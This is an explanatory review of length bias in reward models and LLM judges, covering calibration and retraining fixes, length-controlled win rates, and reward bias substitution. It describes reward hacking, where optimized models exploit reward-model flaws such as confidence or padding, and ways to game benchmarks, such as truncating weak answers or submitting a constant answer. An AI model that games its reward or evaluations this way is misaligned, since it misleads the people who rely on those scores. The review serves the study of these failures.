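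Calibration reverses both rankings. This is correct for the bread question, where the longer answer only repeats itself, but it removes credit that the longer answer to the puncture question deserved. The rewards and lengths are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only those numbers can treat the cases differently.

Subtracting the whole trend is right on average only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Huang and colleagues assume that, among pairs with any given two lengths, the expected difference in true reward is zero. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance if every prompt asks for a concise answer, and they offer a constant $\gamma$ that multiplies the trend before subtraction. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two answers to each question above would tie. With a smaller constant, the complete repair instructions would win, but so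 would the repeated explanation.

### Results of calibration

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Applying a length penalty and then calibration raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Calibration alone raised it by 2.93 points, and the penalty alone by 2.18. A few models got worse, by about one point at most.

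Some of this gain comes from the composition of the test. The shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, and in 90% of its hardest chat questions, so almost any correction that shifts a reward model towards shorter answers will raise its score. The best value of $\gamma$ was 1.4, which more than removes the length trend and makes the reward models favour shorter answers.

How calibration affects a reward model with no length bias is better evidence that it works as intended. The developers of OffsetBias had already trained it against several biases, and its scores had a correlation of −0.04 with length. Calibration left the correlation unchanged, while the fixed penalty moved it to −0.30.

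Huang and colleagues next used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank the 184 models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The table shows the Spearman correlation between those rankings and Chatbot Arena's human votes, averaged over the eight reward models.

| Human ranking | Original rewards | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, February 2024 | 0.845 | 0.949 |
| Arena, August 2024 (more models) | 0.886 | 0.895 |
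| Arena, August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.853 | 0.921 |

Agreement with the February ranking improved a lot, but agreement with the larger August ranking hardly changed, and it fell for two of the eight reward models. The improvement is much clearer when the August ranking is also adjusted for length, which removes the effect of voters' preference for long answers.

Calibration also made the ranking harder to manipulate by requesting shorter or longer answers, with average gameability falling from 30% to 10%. The combination of penalty and calibration that had done best on RewardBench did worse on AlpacaEval, at 12% to 26%. AlpacaEval's answers differ more in length than RewardBench's, so the same penalty per character has a larger effect.

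The last experiment used calibrated rewards for training. Two chat models each generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the chat model was trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Chat model and reward model | Before training | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibrated reward |
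|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Calibration added 7 to 10 points over the original reward, but a simple penalty gave more than half of that gain in every row except the last. With FsfairX, Llama's answers grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters under the original reward and shrank to 1,867 under the calibrated one.

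The length-controlled win rate favors this method because it applies much the same correction as the training did. Benchmarks with known answers are a more independent test. Training lowered the average score on eight such benchmarks in every case, but by less when the reward was calibrated. With GRM, Gemma's average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 under the original reward and to 58.3 under the calibrated one.

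### Separate heads for quality and length

Other methods change how the reward model learns. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounding factor and tries to separate it from what people actually want during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this with two outputs, or heads, on one reward model. The quality head produces $r_Q$ and the length head $r_L$. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, and the loss has two further terms:

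$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

The middle term uses $\rho$, the correlation with length $L$, to push the quality head's correlation towards zero and the length head's towards one. The last term keeps the heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles so that the heads use different features of the text. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning and uses only $r_Q$.

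On a test set of human preferences, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. With two reinforcement-learning algorithms, *ODIN* gave better results at a given length than a length penalty did, as judged by GPT-4. Eight college students comparing answers of similar length also preferred those from the models trained with *ODIN*.

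The quality head still tended to score the longer answer in a pair higher, even though its scores had a near-zero correlation with length. It picked the answer people preferred in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was the longer one, but in only 45.4% of the others. Since people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time, these figures imply that the quality head picked it about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation covers answers to all prompts together, so it can be zero even if the reward model tends to give a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

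Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, report the opposite problem on WebGPT's data, as in the puncture example but on a larger scale. When they trained a reward model with *ODIN*'s method, its error rate on pairs where length seemed to matter to people rose from 19% to 45%. Its error rate on the remaining pairs fell from 64% to 39%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 62.2% to 57.9%.

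Their own method keeps the length head and adds a third head that takes only the prompt as input and sets how much length should count. Length might get a high weight for a request to explain something to a five-year-old and a low weight for a narrow factual question. Overall accuracy rose to 63.2%. A chat model trained on this reward wrote shorter answers than one trained on the ordinary reward (228 tokens against 261). With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 37% of their comparisons and lost 28%. Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by which answer was longer, not by what the question called for, so the error rates on the two groups are only a rough guide to whether the third head sets the weight correctly.

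### Comparing one answer under two prompts

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested how much reward models use the prompt. They replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from a different conversation. The reward models still picked the answer that people had preferred about 60% of the time, nearly as often as with the real prompts, and their choice stayed the same in more than 85% of pairs. People had preferred the longer answer in 59.8% of these pairs, so a model could reach that accuracy by always picking the longer answer.

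Their remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. From each human comparison they build two training examples:

- The preferred answer $y_w$ should score higher with the original prompt $x$ than with $x_1$, a version that adds a length limit the answer breaks.
- The rejected answer $y_l$ should score higher with $x_2$, a version that adds a length limit the answer meets, than with the original prompt.

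The loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to both:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each comparison involves a single text, so the reward model can't satisfy it by giving longer texts higher scores. Training still uses the human choice by raising the preferred answer's score under the original prompt and lowering the rejected answer's.

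The reward model also learns when length is relevant. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance at telling which of two suitable answers met a stated word limit, even though their scores depended heavily on length. Cai and colleagues report that their training reduces length bias and improves how well models follow length instructions, both in reward models and in direct preference optimization. But their training examples state explicit limits such as "150 words or less", so the training may help less with questions that call for a long answer without stating a length, such as how to mend a puncture.

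### Learning the shape of the bias

*ODIN* and the usual length penalty both assume that reward changes linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They train the reward model to keep matching human preferences while making its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the prediction is updated as the reward model changes.

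The learned curve was steep for short answers and flat for long ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A single linear penalty would therefore be too low for short answers and too high for long ones. The corrected reward model raised the length-controlled win rate and reduced verbosity in both best-of-eight selection and direct preference optimization.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty and *ODIN* but not with post-hoc calibration, so it isn't clear that retraining is worth the extra work. Calibration is linear only within each neighbourhood of lengths, so the full fitted trend can bend like their curve, although they describe the method as linear.

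Some recent methods correct for length when the reward model scores an answer, without retraining the model. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to length and removes its contribution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

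### Use with a closed judge

Many searches use a commercial model as the judge, and its developer doesn't share the weights. That rules out most of these methods.

| Method | Human preference labels | Retraining | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration | No | No | Numerical scores |
| Separate quality and length heads | Yes | Yes | Weights |
| Response-conditioned training | Yes, plus prompts with length limits | Yes | Weights |
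| Bias fitting | Yes | Yes | Weights |
| Removing a length direction | Varies | No | Internal activations |

Post-hoc calibration can work with a closed judge that returns probabilities. Huang and colleagues applied it to AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge by converting each probability $p$ into a difference in reward, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and fitting how that difference varies with the difference in length. For example, a probability of 73% becomes a difference in reward of 1.0. If the trend predicts 0.8 from the difference in length, subtracting it leaves 0.2, which converts back to 55%. The resulting ranking agreed with Arena's about as well as AlpacaEval's own length-controlled ranking did.

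A judge that returns only "A" or "B" gives probabilities of 0 or 1, and the formula has no finite value for either. Repeating the question and using the share of votes for A would help only with close pairs, because on other pairs a consistent judge gives the same verdict nearly every time. A logistic regression over many verdicts, like AlpacaEval's, is more practical for judges that return only a letter, though it corrects the average rather than individual verdicts.

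Another option is to collect the closed judge's verdicts, use them as labels to train an open reward model with one of the methods above, and search against that model. This costs more, and the open model will make its own errors.

### A stable link between length and reward

All these methods learn how reward depends on length from one set of answers, then apply the result to answers that a later search produces. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the audit distribution, the answers on which a developer measures the bias, from the distribution that the optimized model produces. The measured dependence on length reflects both the reward model and the set of answers, so it can change when the answers change, even if the reward model stays the same.

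Suppose that few of the answers in the earlier example were longer than 2,000 characters, and that those few rambled, so the fitted trend stays at 3.0 beyond that length. A search then finds neatly organized padding, and the reward model gives a 4,000-character answer padded this way a score of 4.0. Subtracting the trend leaves a corrected score of 1.0, higher than that of any answer in the table. The corrected score now rewards length in the range where the calibration data included few answers.

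The length trend is fitted to answers from all prompts, but a search usually chooses among answers to the same prompt. Length and reward can be related differently for an essay question than for a yes-or-no question, and a single curve will then be wrong for both. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested calibration under best-of-n, it nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward but not the correlations within individual prompts.

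The original calibration experiments hardly test this assumption, because they fitted each trend to the same answers they corrected. Even the training experiment used a fixed set of answers, and no reward model scored what the chat models wrote later. The test in *ODIN* was harder because the model in training kept writing new answers for the quality head to score. In Bu and colleagues' version of that experiment, answers grew from 198 to 206 tokens with the correction, compared with 261 under the ordinary reward.

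Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning. Post-hoc calibration takes little enough compute to refit after every round, and a few hundred scored answers are enough. But refitting changes the scale, so scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and an optimizer that keeps its best candidates from earlier rounds would have to rescore them. Refitting also removes credit from longer answers that really are better.

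## How length-controlled win rates can be gamed

A length-controlled win rate is partly a prediction of how the judge would rule on equal-length answers that were never written. Cross-validation can show that the regression predicts well at the lengths the model used. But where the two answers differed in length, there is no equal-length verdict to check the prediction against.

The prediction is an extrapolation that assumes a short answer would have done about as well as the model's other answers if it had been longer. This is often reasonable for ordinary models, whose developers didn't choose each answer's length with the regression in mind. A developer can break the assumption by making length depend on quality.

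### Ten good answers and ninety short ones

Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions at about the baseline's length. The judge gives it a 60% chance of winning on 10 questions and a 10% chance on the other 90. Its raw win rate is 15%, and so is its length-controlled rate, because there is almost no length difference to correct for.

The developer now cuts the 90 weak answers to a few characters, which lowers their chance of winning to 1%.

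| Answers | Number | Length compared with the baseline | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, left alone | 10 | equal | 60% |
| Weak, cut short | 90 | much shorter | 1% |

The raw win rate falls to 6.9%, as it should. But the regression can explain these verdicts perfectly with a model term of 0.41 and a length coefficient of 5.0 (leaving out the instruction term for simplicity):

$$\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad \sigma(0.41 - 5.0) \approx 0.01$$

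With the length term set to zero, the fitted model then predicts a 60% chance of winning on each of the 100 questions. The length-controlled win rate has risen from 15% to 60%, although the answers got worse.

The regression attributes the 90 losses to shortness, but those answers were already losing at full length. A better fit wouldn't reveal this problem, because the regression already fits the data exactly. AlpacaEval's instruction term would help only to the extent that other models also tend to lose to the baseline on the questions where this model is weak.

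### The truncation test

Dubois and colleagues attacked their own metric by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, about what Claude 2.1 scored with complete answers.

Their defence is regularization, a charge for large length coefficients. In a simple version, the regression minimizes

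$$\text{average prediction error} + \lambda\,\phi^2$$

where $\phi$ is the length coefficient and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. A low model term and a high length coefficient can both explain why the truncated answers lost. The charge makes the second explanation more expensive, so the regression blames the model first and attributes only what remains to length. With this defence, the truncated answers scored 12.2%.

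A much larger penalty would lower that score further, but it would also stop the regression from correcting the scores of models that were not built to game the metric. A second invented model writes longer answers than the baseline on 80 questions and wins 60% of those, but it wins only 40% of the 20 questions on which the answers are equally long. If the difference is entirely verbosity bias, the corrected score should be 40%. The table shows results for both invented models under the same penalty, with prediction error measured by the usual logarithmic loss.

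| $\lambda$ | Model with truncated answers | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.0033 | 40% | 42% |
| 0.014 | 20% | 47% |
| Very large | 7% | 56% |

A very large penalty on the length coefficient shrinks it to zero, and both models' length-controlled win rates then equal their raw win rates. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty weak enough to have no noticeable effect on ordinary models, so the truncated answers still scored more than three times their raw win rate.

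The attack in their test wouldn't have been worth using. The original GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard scored between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact, so truncation lost points even without regularization. Truncation would help only a model with a few excellent answers and many poor ones, like the one in the example. With the simpler corrections, truncation on the same test gained 3.6 points over the raw rate under length normalization, 8.5 under length control and 40.8 under length balancing. The last gain was probably so large because the few intact answers then made up half the score.

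Something similar can happen without any intent to cheat. Tsai and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's ratings, changing one part of the method at a time. The table shows how each version did against GPT-4o's answers.

| Version | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5,324 | 41.8% | 43.9% |
| No GPT-4o answers in the training data | 2,648 | 40.9% | 37.0% |
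| GPT-4o's answer always marked as better | 3,207 | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| No training pairs from earlier rounds | 2,489 | 41.6% | 35.0% |

The raw rates are within about a point of each other, so the full method's lead of seven to nine points comes entirely from the correction. Oddly, the correction raised the score of the version with the longest answers and lowered the other scores. Some of that version's longest answers may have rambled or hit the length limit and lost, which would make its length coefficient negative and raise its corrected score. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, and the last version started from a different model, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

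### Errors that have nothing to do with length

Length control assumes that the judge's verdicts are sound apart from the effect of length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption can fail badly. Their constant answer, unrelated to any question, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, above its raw rate of 76.9% because it was short. The regression adjusts only for length, not for whether a verdict was right, so when a wrong verdict favours a short answer, the correction can make the error larger.

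Length control also fails to remove more ordinary judging errors. In Tsai and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o wrote reference answers for the training data, rated the candidate answers, supplied the opposing answers in the evaluation and judged the result. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the 41.4% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Part of that gain may come from writing more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of this effect, known as preference leakage, which found an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family.

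When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the 8B model gained 8.4 points rather than 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that GPT-4o gives better ratings, or that training on its ratings fits a model to GPT-4o's preferences as a judge. Length control can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Small models with very high scores

Cheating by giving the same answer to every prompt is easy to spot once someone reads the answers. A more common problem is a small model that answers sensibly but scores far above clearly stronger models.

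Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a method of preference training that produced several such models. Its reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\beta$ is a constant. Removing the division by length lengthened a Mistral model's answers from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and lowered its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. For the models below, the researchers generated up to five answers per prompt and used a separate reward model to decide which were better. GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU tests general knowledge.

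| Model | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, low learning rate | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, medium learning rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, high learning rate | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| SimPO, released version | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

The Llama version with the highest learning rate had a length-controlled win rate close to GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0% and well above Llama 3 70B's 34.4%, but it had lost 21 points in mathematics. This was the version Meng and colleagues released, and they investigated the loss after users complained. Anyone who chose among these versions by length-controlled win rate would have picked the most damaged one. Longer answers can't explain its score, because its answers averaged 1,777 characters, compared with 1,920 for the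 original model.

Adding a term to the training objective that keeps the preferred answers likely lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured in a different test setup, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

Gemma's results support the metric better. Its knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed after tuning. Meng and colleagues used only automatic metrics during development, then submitted the tuned model to Chatbot Arena to see whether people agreed. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, ahead of the original model at 36th and every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Arena voters preferred the tuned version, although they also reward style.

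Training improved the tuned Gemma, but its length-controlled win rate greatly exaggerated how good it had become. Its rate of 72.4% was 17 points above GPT-4 Turbo's and 15 points above GPT-4o's 57.5% on the leaderboard. If those leads reflected what people prefer, the model would have been near the top of Arena, not in 25th place.

Gemma's score was high even before this training. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the original 9B model an Arena rating of 1187, almost the same as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 1186. Yet Gemma's length-controlled win rate was 51.1%, compared with 35.3% for GPT-4. Google may have trained Gemma on something that resembles the judge's preferences, but AlpacaEval's relatively simple questions may also give a larger model few chances to show its advantages.

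### Whether the 0.98 correlation lasted

The best argument for length control was its correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking in early 2024. Later comparisons found lower correlations. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 on nine models, which is too few for a precise estimate. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists scores for 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, alongside their style-controlled Arena ratings, and these imply a rank correlation of 0.91. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) provides the most informative check, comparing 23 models with Arena's rankings of April 2025.

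| Comparison | Models | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* | 15 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues, style-controlled Arena | 23 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary Arena | 23 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Length control made a large difference among the 15 models but none among the 23. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.75 is consistent with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The gap between 0.75 and 0.76 is therefore meaningless, but the drop from 0.98 is probably real.

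Some of the errors are large. In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 22nd on Arena with style control and Gemma 2 9B ranked 74th. The raw win rate put them in the right order (33.6% and 29.1%), but the length-controlled win rate reversed it (39.2% and 44.9%). Gemma's 44.9% is six points below the figure Meng and colleagues give for the same model, so one model's score can vary noticeably between evaluations.

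This evidence doesn't establish that the decline in correlation is an example of Goodhart's law. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the stronger models in their sample, which are harder to tell apart, and they found lower correlations than at release for all the alignment benchmarks they tested. Most of the 23 models are also general releases by large companies, not research models that someone tuned while tracking their AlpacaEval scores. Adding models like the tuned Gemma would probably have lowered the correlation further.

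This is a problem for the metric's main use, comparing methods of preference training. Researchers in that field often choose settings by the same score they report, and a correlation measured on general releases is weak evidence about models tuned this way. The older figure is still influential, however. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports the length-controlled rate on the grounds that it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena". In Liu and colleagues' comparison with the style-controlled ranking, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.91, and IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can score without a judge, had a correlation of 0.92.

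## What happens when optimization continues against a corrected score

Correcting a score for length changes which answers score highest, but optimization still favors the highest-scoring answers. If the judge also overrates confidence, formatting or flattery, those features may now determine which answers win. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a correction removes one bias from a score and optimization then exploits another feature correlated with it.

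Length and confidence are plausibly linked, because expressing doubt takes words and a hedged answer is often longer than a confident one. Reward models also tend to overrate confidence. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, adding a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical answer raised its score. A length bonus partly offsets that preference by raising the scores of hedged answers, so a correction that removes the bonus gives short, confident answers the advantage.

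### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model's answers vary in length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the two follow a joint bell curve. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum, the average features have shifted by

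$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,w$$

where $w$ holds the reward's weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Let the correlation between length and confidence be −0.4, the weights 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, and $\beta$ 1. Before and after a correction removes the weight on length, the shifts are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

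The correction works for length, since answers become slightly shorter instead of much longer. But confidence now rises by 0.5 instead of 0.1, because the length bonus had held it down by favouring long answers, which tend to be less confident. The reward's weight on confidence is the same in both cases, so inspecting the reward would not reveal a new problem.

Tuning the correction until length stays constant doesn't help much. When the corrected score has a remaining weight of 0.2 on length, length doesn't change, but confidence still rises by 0.42.

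Accuracy can fall in the same way. If accuracy has a 0.3 correlation with length, removing the length weight lowers average accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations compared with training on the uncorrected reward.

Best-of-n has no $\beta$, and it always picks the top candidate however small the differences in score are. The expected shift is then

$$\Delta = e_n\,\frac{\Sigma\,w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}$$

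where $e_n$ is the constant from the drift formula, 1.42 for eight candidates. The table adds a third feature, quality, which has a weight of 1 and is independent of the other two.

| Average shift, best of eight | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Confidence | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Quality | +1.0 | +1.3 |

When a score stops rewarding length, optimization selects more strongly for everything else the score rewards, including quality. The correction can therefore be worth making even if it also strengthens selection for other biases. Whether it helps overall depends on the other weights and correlations, which a developer usually doesn't know.

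### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To test for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. They subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from each reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and 600 training steps per run.

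Each of the twelve trained models then answered 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave the probability that each answer was right. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a check on overall ability.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
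| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. With the larger penalty, the models also stated higher confidence and got far more trivia questions wrong, and their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

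"Overconfident" is accurate but slightly misleading, because confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The gap between them grew from 24 to 43 points, and about four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy.

The experiment also doesn't establish that a preference for confidence caused the fall. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the penalized models refused more questions. A harsh penalty might simply damage a small model's free-form answers. The stable MMLU score is some evidence against general damage, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, which a length penalty is unlikely to affect.

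The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the larger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes under the smaller penalty were at or near the threshold for statistical significance. All twelve runs used the same starting model, reward model and set of prompts.

A length penalty might also have increased agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty could favour them. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often models abandoned an answer after the user questioned it, so a feature that correlates with shorter answers will not necessarily increase under a length penalty.

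Optimization can exploit reward models through many other features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the same Skywork model, which tested 17 features and found 10 that the model rewarded but a strong judge disfavored. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, with excessive refusals as the remaining problem. Developers therefore can't assume that confidence will be the next feature to grow.

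### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc calibration, which subtracts the length trend from reward-model scores. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best answer, once with calibration and once without. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among 64 answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers. The table's length-controlled win rate compares the calibrated choice with the uncalibrated one.

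| Reward model | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate of calibrated choice | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 → +0.05 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

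For all three Skywork models, calibration turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. On GSM8K it did the opposite, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions. The effect on the chosen answers was mixed and mostly small, but mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points with AllenAI's model.

Differences between prompts can explain such reversals. Suppose essay questions get long answers with high scores and factual questions get short answers with low scores. Across all answers, the score might rise by 2 points per 1,000 characters, but by only 0.5 among answers to the same question. Subtracting the overall trend makes the corrected score fall by 1.5 points per 1,000 characters within each question, so it favours shorter answers.

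One remedy that Lamparth and colleagues recommend is to subtract each prompt's average length and average reward before estimating the trend:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_{x,i}(L_{xi}-\bar{L}_x)(r_{xi}-\bar{r}_x)}{\sum_{x,i}(L_{xi}-\bar{L}_x)^2}$$

This is the version for a single feature. $L_{xi}$ and $r_{xi}$ are the length and reward of answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and bars denote averages over the answers to that prompt. In the essay example, it would give the correct estimate, 0.5.

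The second correction in the re-test, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction for length from the reward model's internal activations. It moved the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts towards zero for all five reward models. For four of the models, the corrected choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, but for AllenAI's they won only 46.2%. The correction derives its length direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, which may be why it did better than calibration.

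Lamparth and Fein worked on both the second correction and the re-test, so this comparison is not neutral. They also used calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. The re-test supports the claim that an overall correlation near zero can hide a problem more strongly than the claim that one correction is better.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

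Developers usually validate a length correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the corrected score no longer correlates with length and still picks the better answer in most pairs. But the features that vary with length depend on the model, so a test set written by other models doesn't show which features vary with length in the answers of the model being optimized.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no amount of analysis of the fixed set can make up for this. Let $\tilde{R}$ be the original score, $M(\tilde{R})$ the corrected score, $R$ the true quality and $\Phi$ the list of features. Consider any benchmark result $B$ that depends only on the joint distribution of

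$$\big(\tilde{R},\ M(\tilde{R}),\ R,\ \Phi\big)$$

on the test set. This covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and style-controlled accuracy on fixed pairs. The theorem states that there are four starting models for which every such $B$ is identical, although optimizing them against the corrected score leads to four different outcomes.

The proof uses the formula from the worked example. The original score is length plus confidence plus accuracy, the correction removes length, and only accuracy counts as true quality. The table uses a version of the construction with simple numbers and $\beta = 1$. Its last columns compare optimizing against the corrected score with optimizing against the original.

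| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows use the same test set, score and correction, and differ only in the correlations in the starting model's answers. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not be enough to predict which answers the optimized model will write.

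The theorem shows that test-set results can fail to separate these outcomes, but they can still be useful. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 with results under PPO. These correlations are high enough to rule out poor reward models but too low to certify a particular correction.

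There is also an exception when the test set consists of the starting model's own answers. A developer who knows $\beta$ can then estimate what the optimized model will do by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. This works badly when optimization favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, which is likely in a long search.

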